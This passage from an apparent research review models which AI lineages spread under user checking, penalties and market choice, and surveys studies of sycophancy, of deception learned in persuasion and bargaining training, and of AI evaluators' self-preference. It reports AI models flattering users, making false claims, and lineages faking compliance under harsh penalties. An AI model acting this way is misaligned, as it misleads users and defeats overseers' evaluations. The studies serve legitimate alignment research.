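Lo and Zhao assume that some people check and the rest support AI at random. If those who check are 90% accurate, about 73% of people in the example must check for average accuracy to reach 0.79. Below that share, checking takes effort but has no effect on which lineages spread. Above it, checking is worthwhile only if those who check get some benefit that others do not. If the effort of checking offsets a tenth of what a person who checks would privately gain from fully helpful AI, checking becomes worthwhile once about 81% of people do it. In that case, checking dies out if 78% of people check at the start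 and spreads to everyone if 85% do. If there is no private benefit, it dies out from any starting point.

In this part of the model, habits spread because people who have them leave more descendants. That would take many human generations, but people can copy one another's habits within months. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this faster process. Users choose whether to adopt an AI product and how often to check it, and developers choose whether to pay extra to make it safe. Both groups tend to copy whoever is doing best.

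In one set of simulations by Bashir and colleagues, a safe product was worth 4 units to a user. When checks cost little, developers soon all made safe products. When each check cost 0.5 units, safety rose and fell in cycles. Users stopped checking once developers behaved well, developers then cut back on safety, and some users started checking again. When a check cost 1 unit, developers stopped making safe products and users eventually stopped using the products. Bashir and colleagues also show that when users never check, safe products can last only if the penalty for unsafe products exceeds the extra cost of safety.

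People stop checking for different reasons in the two models. Lo and Zhao find that more helpful AI can make checking more worthwhile, but that people who never check may still share the benefits. In the simulations by Bashir and colleagues, people have no immediate reason to check when developers behave well. One remedy is to have a few specialists check on everyone's behalf. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users base their trust on how effective the regulators are, which sustains trustworthy AI as long as regulation does not cost too much.

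### Penalties under imperfect evaluation

People can also penalise AI models that they judge to be self-directed, for example by giving them less computing power. Lo and Zhao study this in a simpler version of the mathematical model, without shocks or rewards. If the penalty reduces growth by less than helping does, self-directed lineages still grow faster. The penalty must be larger when evaluations contain errors, because some self-directed copies escape it and some helpful ones receive it.

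A penalty can also be too large. Evaluators sometimes penalise helpful copies by mistake, and a harsher penalty makes each mistake more damaging to the lineage. If the penalty is harsh enough, a lineage does better by only appearing to comply than by complying. Selection therefore favours genuine help only within a range of penalties, and if evaluation is poor enough, no penalty works. More accurate evaluation widens the range at both ends, so a developer who sees little improvement from a penalty should check the evaluation before making the penalty harsher.

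The effect of a penalty also wears off after people remove it. Suppose being fully helpful makes a lineage 5% smaller each cycle than it would otherwise be, people support all lineages equally, and shocks are rare. After 50 cycles, the ratio of a fully helpful lineage's size to a self-directed one's falls to about 8% of its starting value.

### When the evaluation target is wrong

The evaluators in the models above know what they want but make mistakes in recognising it. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, considers an evaluator that aims at the wrong behaviour. In each cycle, one of two actions succeeds, and only copies that chose it reproduce. A lineage grows fastest if the share of its copies choosing each action equals the share of cycles in which that action succeeds.

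Suppose action A succeeds in 60% of cycles. In one lineage, 60% of copies already choose A, while in the other, 40% do. In each cycle, the second lineage generates variants of itself, keeps the one its evaluator rates best, and continues learning from that variant. But the evaluator wrongly treats 50% of copies choosing A as ideal.

The paper measures how much growth a lineage loses by not behaving ideally. In simulations with a correct target, a population that generated one variant per cycle took 6.2 cycles on average to remove 99% of this loss. With ten variants it took 3.9. The misspecified-target theorem shows that a wrong target does not slow the search in the long run. More variants only bring the lineage to 50% sooner. Its scores keep improving, but its real loss of growth settles at

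0.6 · log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02

or about 2% per cycle.

Competition can correct this error because the number of copies depends on which action succeeds, not on the evaluator's scores. The lineage that was right from the start gains about 2% per cycle on its rival. If it began at a hundredth of the rival's size, it would catch up after about 230 cycles. Smaller errors take longer to correct because they give the correct lineage a smaller advantage. If the evaluator had aimed at 55%, the advantage would be only 0.5% per cycle and catching up would take about 900 cycles.

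A lineage with the right behaviour must also exist already, because nothing in the mathematical model would create one. A developer who applies the same mistaken benchmark to every candidate may have discarded that lineage, so the correction is more likely to come from a rival with different tests. The "right" behaviour is only whatever makes a lineage grow. Competition can therefore correct the mistake of tuning a coding model to a benchmark that doesn't resemble customers' real work, but it can't correct a trait that customers themselves reward by mistake, as in Harris's result on deception.

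### Do users restore AI or replace it?

People today seldom have to rescue a model, because they can use another one. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of AI chat services in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about the services they used, 82% used at least two, and the average was 2.8. The researchers recruited mainly through technology forums, so the figures probably overstate how many services the general public uses. Businesses also use more than one model, and *Demand for LLMs* (2025) reports that a single app typically uses several.

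Many customers do switch providers, but not immediately. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that a user's chat history and personal settings don't move easily to a new provider. It cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In mid-2025, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic, although they cost around six times as much as open models that performed nearly as well. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23%.

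Customers' ability to switch between AI models undermines the insurance argument. In the mathematical model, a shock hits all AI at once, so nobody has a working rival to switch to. When only one company's AI model fails, its customers can leave, and the company loses business however helpful its model was. Switching weakens the argument about regular rewards much less. Customers already reward AI models every day by using and paying for them, and this favours helpful models if customers can recognise help.

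Real failures also differ from the shocks in the mathematical model. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analysed 156 serious incidents in a large Microsoft service that runs AI models. About 96% affected only one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a model. Automatic monitoring detected about 74%, and engineers resolved many by rerouting traffic or adding capacity. The weights were normally still in storage, so the lineage was never in danger. Automatic repair also restores helpful and self-directed models alike. In the equations, it has the same effect as AI's capacity to restore itself, even though people own the repair system. A government order to withdraw a developer's AI models would be closer to the mathematical model's shocks, because every public copy would stop at once and people would decide whether to bring them back.

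The closest case of users restoring a model is OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). GPT-4o had not failed, but the protest shows what people may reward when they ask for a model back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed personal attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks.

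Users' attachment to a model may be a poor guide to how much it benefits them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two other OpenAI models in 14 scripted emotional conversations. Many users had said that the newer models lacked empathy, and people had campaigned for that quality, but the average empathy scores ranged only from 8.73 to 8.83 out of 10. GPT-4o was worse than GPT-5-mini at noticing a crisis (8.41 against 9.20) and better at avoiding unsafe advice (9.70 against 9.28). The researchers used their own company's automated scoring tool, which may have missed what users valued. Even so, these results give little reason to assume that targeting accuracy is anywhere near 90%.

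### Estimating targeting accuracy

Estimating targeting accuracy would require a list of AI models that failed or lost funding, an independent audit of how much each had helped people, and a record of which ones people then supported. The audit should predate the failure, so that the outcome can't influence it. Suppose people restored 32 of 40 helpful models (80%) and 24 of 40 unhelpful ones (60%). No single value of s fits both rates, because the mathematical model assumes that they add up to 100%, so the two rates should go into the equations separately. With the example's other figures, selection would favour not helping, because unhelpful models would recover three-quarters as often as helpful ones.

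Such events may be too rare to give a reliable estimate. Lo and Zhao know of no series of events from which to estimate even the probability of a shock. But targeting accuracy can be divided into two parts that are easier to measure:

s = s₀(1 − ε) + (1 − s₀)ε

Here ε is the probability that evaluators misjudge a model, and s₀ is the probability that an institution supports a model it has judged helpful. If s₀ is 0.95 and evaluators misjudge 10% of models, accuracy is 0.86, which is above the minimum of 0.79 in the example. If they misjudge 20%, accuracy is 0.77, and selection no longer favours help.

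Researchers could estimate s₀ from funding and purchasing records, if those records show what the buyer believed about each model. They could measure the regular reward by checking usage records to see whether models with better audits gain customers when prices and abilities are similar. They can estimate ε without waiting for any model to fail, by asking users or professional evaluators to choose between answers of known quality and counting how often they prefer the worse one.

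## Experiments on what users and evaluators reward

Researchers have measured how often people and AI evaluators prefer the worse of two answers, and whether people prefer the worse of two models. During training, a developer has one model produce many answers, lets people or programs pick the better ones, and adjusts the weights so that similar answers become more likely. This happens before anyone can adopt the model, so the effects of training belong in the transmission term of the Price equation. Customers choose only among finished models, so a trait can do well in training and badly in the market. For example, a rater who sees one flattering answer may reward it, but a customer who follows flattering advice for six months may find out that it was bad.

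### Agreement in the ratings used for training

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five showed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When users questioned correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time.

To see whether human ratings encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Agreement with those beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the crowdworkers' choices. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the crowdworkers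 also rewarded truthfulness.

Developers usually train a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people would choose, and then tune the assistant to score well with it. When Sharma and colleagues selected answers that scored well with the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they gave the same preference model a conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers, the answers it scored highest were more truthful. The preference model could therefore identify more truthful answers than the ones it normally scored highest.

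Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated claims that deserved agreement from claims that didn't. The researchers, mostly at Meta, used an AI model to grade 41,783 examples from three sets of human ratings. Its grades matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

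| Claim in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. Community Alignment is a dataset of choices made by people in five countries, and it was designed to capture diverse values. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers were equally agreeable in 52% of pairs, and the more agreeable answer won 59% of the rest. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer won only 52% of the pairs that differed in agreeableness.

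Arena visitors rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims most strongly, perhaps because many were asking about their own lives, while HH-RLHF crowdworkers were only role-playing as users. But the two answers in an Arena pair usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways. The differences between datasets suggest that a developer can weaken selection for sycophancy by changing who rates answers and what they are asked to judge.

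Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training on people's choices. It shows that whether RLHF makes a model agree with users more or less depends on the covariance between agreement and the learned reward, across the answers the model already tends to give. This covariance resembles the selection term in the Price equation, with answers in place of models and reward in place of fitness.

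Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, sets the difference in reward at

r_agree − r_disagree = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2

In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k·r), where r is the answer's reward and k is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If half of the model's answers agreed with the user at first, 73% would agree at k = 5 and 88% at k = 10, even though raters still preferred agreement only 55% of the time. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward between agreeing and disagreeing answers were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop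 training from increasing sycophancy.

### Which finished models people prefer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how people respond to whole models as well as single replies. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as unjustified. After eight rounds of conversation, people who had used the approving version rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher than those who had used the other. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

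In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from a Reddit post and read a single reply. Across all three experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher than that of non-sycophantic ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported two of the experiments in a preprint. The third experiment varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. They rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them, but preferred sycophantic replies in both cases.

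These experiments compared a model that approved of the participant's behaviour with one that disapproved. People may prefer approval to disapproval without preferring it to balanced advice. Each participant also tried only one version, so the researchers measured what people said they would do rather than which product they chose.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each talked briefly with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version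 were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Since 45.4% picked one of the less agreeable versions, a developer who sold only a sycophantic model would lose many customers to rivals.

The same researchers assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no AI for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version consistently found the conversations more helpful than users of the other versions did. But by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Few people would blame a chatbot for this, so the harm might not drive users away. About 84% of participants assigned to an AI completed all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between versions, but this is weak evidence of loyalty because the researchers paid people to finish.

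Other experiments suggest that the reward for agreement has limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no special instructions about agreement. The table shows each version's accuracy after repeated challenges from a simulated user, alongside ratings from the participants who talked to it.

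| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Rating compared with the baseline version |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lower on respect, satisfaction and trust |
| Baseline | 59.6% | – |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference |

Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the objective version, which was the most accurate, and 4.41 with the baseline. Making the model more sycophantic than the baseline did not detectably raise satisfaction. If customers behave the same way, their choices would keep sycophancy near its present level rather than increase it. Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a colder tone, so a model that corrected people more warmly might avoid the drop in satisfaction. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so participants didn't knowingly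 prefer wrong answers.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes what breeders call a correlated response, in which selecting for one trait also changes others. Obvious flattery can also backfire. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with an AI that either moved toward their opinions or kept a balanced view, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Moving toward the user's opinion increased trust when the tone was neutral but reduced it when the AI also paid compliments. Selection by users might therefore remove obvious flattery while preserving agreement that users don't notice.

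People often don't notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students debugged machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that supported their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot, but rated both equally helpful and reliable, and 71% reported no difference between them. The study is small, but it shows why even customers who want accuracy may fail to select for it. A customer who uses only one model can't compare results as these students could.

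### Blind votes and leaderboards

Blind-vote leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena let users compare models directly. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Thousands of these votes produce a ranking of models. The ranking may influence customers, and developers can use it to decide which version to release.

The leaderboard converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, on a scale borrowed from chess ratings:

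P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

Not counting ties, two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. The operators choose the scores that best fit all the recorded votes, so two models can be ranked even if visitors have never compared them directly. A model can gain points by being correct, by being pleasant or by agreeing with the visitor, and its score doesn't separate these reasons.

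*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers could test many private versions at once without having to publish them all. Meta tested 43, with 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on a separate one for models that handle images. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, each scored with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the one with the highest score. Luck will make the published score about 20 points too high on average, which raises the predicted win rate against an equally good rival from 50% to 53%.

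If the versions really differ, private testing also selects for whatever voters like. The developer is then practising methodical selection with the vote as a proxy, and can unintentionally choose a more agreeable version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached the top on March 4, 2025. Its simulations show that parallel testing could cause such rapid turnover, but don't prove that it did here.

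The leaderboard's operators announced stricter submission policies in April 2025, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. They later changed the default ranking to one that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. This adjustment reduces the reward for long or heavily formatted answers, but it doesn't remove any reward for agreeing with the voter.

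### Tuning models to win customers and votes

A developer could also train a model directly on commercial success. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. An audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between two messages at a time. The researchers then trained each model on the messages the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

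The experiment therefore tests selection among answers during training, with market success as the criterion. Afterwards, each tuned model competed against its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. These are the results with text feedback:

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | False or misleading messages, before | After |
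|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, despite instructions to remain truthful. The clearest case was Qwen on social media, where the share of posts with false claims nearly tripled. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so deception was not necessary for success.

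The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off look tidier than it was because they combine results from different training methods or models. Its summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% rise came from training Llama with text feedback, which increased its sales by 5.9 points. The 6.3-point gain came from the simpler method, which increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%. For elections, the summary pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

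The 14.0% rise is also only about a third of a percentage point. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and two of the checks flagged 2.54% both before and after training. Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, this would explain only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. Most of Llama's gain in sales therefore came from something other than the deception GPT-4o detected. Harris's theorem assumes that deception adds to fitness, but these results don't measure that contribution or show that it is large.

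El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches increased again, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. False claims in election messages did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. The researchers also showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who preferred the tuned Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the tuning made the pitches more persuasive to people, but it does not show that people reward false claims. Real customers can check facts, return products and warn others, while the simulated ones could only choose between two messages.

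Later experiments with other tasks give mixed results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes AI agents trained to bargain for their own gain. Both buyers and sellers became better at bargaining and less honest, although their training did not specifically reward deception. The dishonesty appeared more in their offers than in their language, so a check for obviously deceptive wording might miss it. When both sides had this training, the joint outcome got worse.

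*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports contrary results. In simulated customer service, training that favoured the company's interests did not significantly increase how often models lied, and training on honest answers made them lie less often. The experiments covered only a few models, so they could have missed a modest increase. Training on answers graded for deception made lies more successful in some conversations without clearly making them more frequent. A developer who measures only how often a model lies could therefore miss a change in how much harm each lie does.

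The payment rule may explain part of the difference between experiments. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic markets, accuracy rose when wrong answers were fined and fell when only output length mattered. El and Zou's audience rewarded persuasion and could not fine false claims.

### When AI models do the judging

Developers often use AI models as evaluators because they are faster and cheaper than people. An evaluator may choose among answers during training or compare finished models before release, so its biases can affect both stages. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) cites evidence that AI evaluators can favour answers because of their length or the order in which they appear. Developers can reduce the effect of order by running every comparison in both orders.

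AI evaluators may also prefer their own output. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes earlier work in which leading models recognised and favoured their own answers, and stronger recognition increased the bias. Fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. If a developer uses the same model to write and judge candidate answers, training may therefore reinforce that model's habits whether or not users like them.

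A good model should often prefer its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early tests for self-preference confused bias with real differences in quality. Suppose an evaluator picks its own answers over a rival's in 80% of comparisons, while independent judges pick those answers in 75%. Only five of the evaluator's 30 points above an even split then suggest bias. The independent judges must not share the evaluator's tastes, which is hard to ensure when they are AI models too. Using math problems with known solutions avoids this difficulty but reveals little about bias in judging essays or advice.

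An evaluator's preference for related models would matter even more for selection. *Beyond the Surface* mentions research on "preference leakage", in which an evaluator favours models trained on data that it or a closely related model produced. A distilled model could then win a comparison partly because it is related to the evaluator. If many developers relied on the same evaluator, they could all select for its style, and their models would become more alike even if customers wanted variety.

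Instructions to an evaluator can also select for traits their writer didn't intend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, and identified 20, including empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the emphasised values. Values picked at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it, so the experiment is evidence that a well-meant instruction can promote sycophancy, but not that most do.

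### From preferences to market share

These experiments are fairly good evidence that, in the short term, people prefer some agreement to frequent disagreement. They are much weaker evidence that people prefer ever more sycophancy, since extra agreement did not increase approval in one study and open flattery reduced trust in another. Most of the evidence on deception comes from simulated audiences, and whether deception was rewarded depended on the task, the model and the penalty for being caught.

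None of the experiments measured how much any of these traits changes a model's market share, and a 13% higher rating for "would use again" can't be converted into 13% more users. Participants did not pay for the models, and researchers kept the competing versions similar in other ways. Real customers might accept a blunt model because it is cheaper or writes better code, or keep a sycophantic one because their employer chose it.

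Small effects could still matter if they lasted. Suppose two companies start with the same number of customers, and the one with the more agreeable model keeps 91% of its customers each month while the other keeps 90%. After two years, the company with the more agreeable model will have 30% more of its original customers left than the other. An experiment would need about 13,500 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one-point difference in a single month, and the largest experiment here had 1,364 people in total.

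AI companies have enough users to test whether more agreeable models keep more paying customers. They could randomly assign customers to versions that differ only in how readily they agree with users, then record who stays and pays over several months. They would also have to track whether the results influenced the next model, because higher sales affect later models only if the developer builds on the version that sold better. User ratings can affect models more directly when developers train on them, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

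Customers can select only among the models on offer, and training may already have made those models alike. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did on average. If every available model is about equally sycophantic, even a strong preference for honest advice would barely affect which models spread.

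## Records of adoption, spending, computing power and descent

Unlike the experiments on sycophancy and deception, commercial records can show which models gained customers, money, computing power and descendants. But customers were not assigned to models at random, so a model may have spread because it was better than its rivals, because it was cheaper or because a popular app offered it first.

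### What the usage records cover

The largest public record of use comes from OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly software developers. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, could see which model each customer used, when and how much, but not what anyone wrote.

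OpenRouter handles a small and unusual part of the market. Its records leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that run models on their own machines. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) therefore checked many of their findings in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* against records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Azure processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter handled in the whole year.

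Closed models served about 70% of OpenRouter's tokens over the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13%, but their share rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. The researchers described about 30% as the current equilibrium share for all open models. Demirer and colleagues report a less stable share for open models, which rose from about 25% of tokens in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December.

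Chinese models later took the majority of OpenRouter's traffic. In the week ending November 22, 2026, six of them accounted for 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens OpenRouter processed, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Two DeepSeek models ranked first and second. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that use of the four leading American developers' closed models was still rising in July 2026, although their share of traffic had fallen sharply. These models were less fit, in the evolutionary sense, than their rivals because use of the rivals grew faster.

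A model's share can also change because its customers' work grows or shrinks. In 2025, more than half of the tokens from open models went to role-play and storytelling, while over 80% of those from Anthropic's models went to programming and other technical work. If programmers double their token use, Anthropic's share will rise without anyone switching models.

### What happens after a release

*Demand for LLMs*, by the economist Andrey Fradkin, examined three model releases in early 2025. Use of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks, although it sometimes kept growing more slowly. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues later extended this work to more releases and found that new models gained their users in different ways.

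When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of rivals such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed little, so the Claude lineage gained little from them. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google had released three weeks earlier, grew quickly without a visible drop in the use of other leading models, though those models lost share because they grew more slowly.

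These before-and-after comparisons assume that nothing else important happened in the same weeks. If a large app joined OpenRouter just as a model came out, the comparison would count the app's traffic as an effect of the release. The economists also chose releases that had succeeded, so their cases don't show how often a new model fails to attract users.

Individual models lose their position quickly. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 was on the market in February of that year. They had about 30% of the platform's tokens in September and about 60% in December. Developers kept their positions somewhat longer, but Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year.

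Demirer and colleagues also found that no single model led in every kind of work. On an index of benchmark results, weighted by use, the models that programmers used averaged 0.51 and those that translators used averaged 0.32. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. An improvement in ability that attracts programmers may therefore make almost no difference to translators.

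### Using several models and staying with one

Popular apps typically use several models, but Azure's records suggest that individual companies concentrate their use more on one. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of Azure's business customers used only one model in a given month, down from over three quarters in mid-2023. Most companies that used two or more gave over 90% of their work to one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of these companies were trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work between models. An app can appear to use many models simply because its customers choose different ones.

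Customers who try alternatives don't always switch. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped customers by the month in which they first used a model, then tracked how many kept using it. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it five months later, an average loss of about 17% a month. Customers who adopted the same models in later months stopped using them sooner.

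The researchers compare this to Cinderella's slipper. In their account, a new model is sometimes the first that can do a particular job, and customers who had been waiting for one build their systems around it. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation. People who adopt a model in its first month may be more committed developers than those who arrive later, and they might have stayed with any good model.

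Retention can stay high even after customers stop preferring a model, because rebuilding software around another one takes work. Low retention may reflect upgrades within a lineage. Someone who moves from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 counts as a loss for the older model but remains an Anthropic customer. Some customers who left DeepSeek's models came back a few months later, perhaps after trying the alternatives.

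### How much price matters

Estimates of customers' response to price range from almost nothing to very large, mainly because researchers have compared different things. Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's use against its price and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This comparison probably understates the effect of price, because expensive models are usually better, and their quality attracts customers whom the price would otherwise drive away.

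Demirer and colleagues removed differences in quality by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. They estimated an elasticity of −1.11, so a company whose price is 1% lower serves about 1.1% more tokens. A 10% cut would bring it about 12% more tokens and 1% more revenue. The estimate measures how price affects the choice of host, not the choice of model. For many requests, OpenRouter's software chooses the host, taking price into account.

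A third comparison follows the whole platform over time. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026. Spending rose 7.6-fold, and the average price per token fell 83%. If cheaper tokens had caused all the growth in use, the elasticity would be

ln(44) / ln(44/7.6) ≈ 2.2

in size. But customers found many new uses for AI over those ten months, which would have raised demand at any price. The average price also falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no model changes its price. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens reportedly grew from 18% of OpenRouter's requests in January to 41% in June.

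Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so they may respond differently to price changes. Awan and colleagues asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, 22% would choose a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 15% would stop using AI tools. The question was hypothetical, and people often put off cancelling a subscription.

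Price differences between models can also show how much customers value things that benchmarks don't measure. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost almost 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark results, but accounted for only a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. The closed models may have been better in ways that the benchmarks missed. Customers may also have paid extra for a familiar name, better support or more confidence about privacy, which are not traits of the models' weights.

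### Free offers, contracts and defaults

xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week of its release in August 2025. xAI had subsidised the price and made deals with coding apps, one of which, Roo Code, offered the model free. Programmers may also have liked the model, but its early success can't show how much.

Contracts limit which models customers compare. During the period covered by the Azure records, Microsoft offered OpenAI's models but not yet Anthropic's, so a company that bought all its AI through Azure could choose GPT-4o without rejecting Claude. Wide availability doesn't guarantee that customers will use a model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) gives the example of QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that many companies hosted but few customers used.

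A model's popularity can also bring it more users. OpenRouter publicly ranks models by tokens processed, so a model that gains use for any reason becomes more visible to developers looking for one.

Programs now generate most of the use that these rankings count. OpenRouter labels some access keys, the codes that customers' software uses to connect, as belonging to AI agents. Those keys accounted for 76% of its 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). A developer may still have picked the model, but the agent determines how many requests it makes. One developer's choice of default model can therefore affect the rankings more than the choices of thousands of chatbot users.

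Developers sometimes test a model under another name, which removes the effect of reputation. In April 2025, OpenAI offered an early version of GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter as "Optimus Alpha", and programmers used it heavily. But the model was free, so the test didn't separate the effect of its quality from that of its price. A better test would charge the usual price for the unnamed model, then reveal the name and see whether use changed.

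### How money becomes computing power

Customers' choices affect the next generation of models only if the developer spends the resulting money on research and training. A developer uses revenue and investors' money to contract for chips and data centres, often years in advance. It then divides the machines among serving customers, running experiments and training successors. Harris's definition of fitness, the computing power that people give a model's successors, covers only the last two uses.

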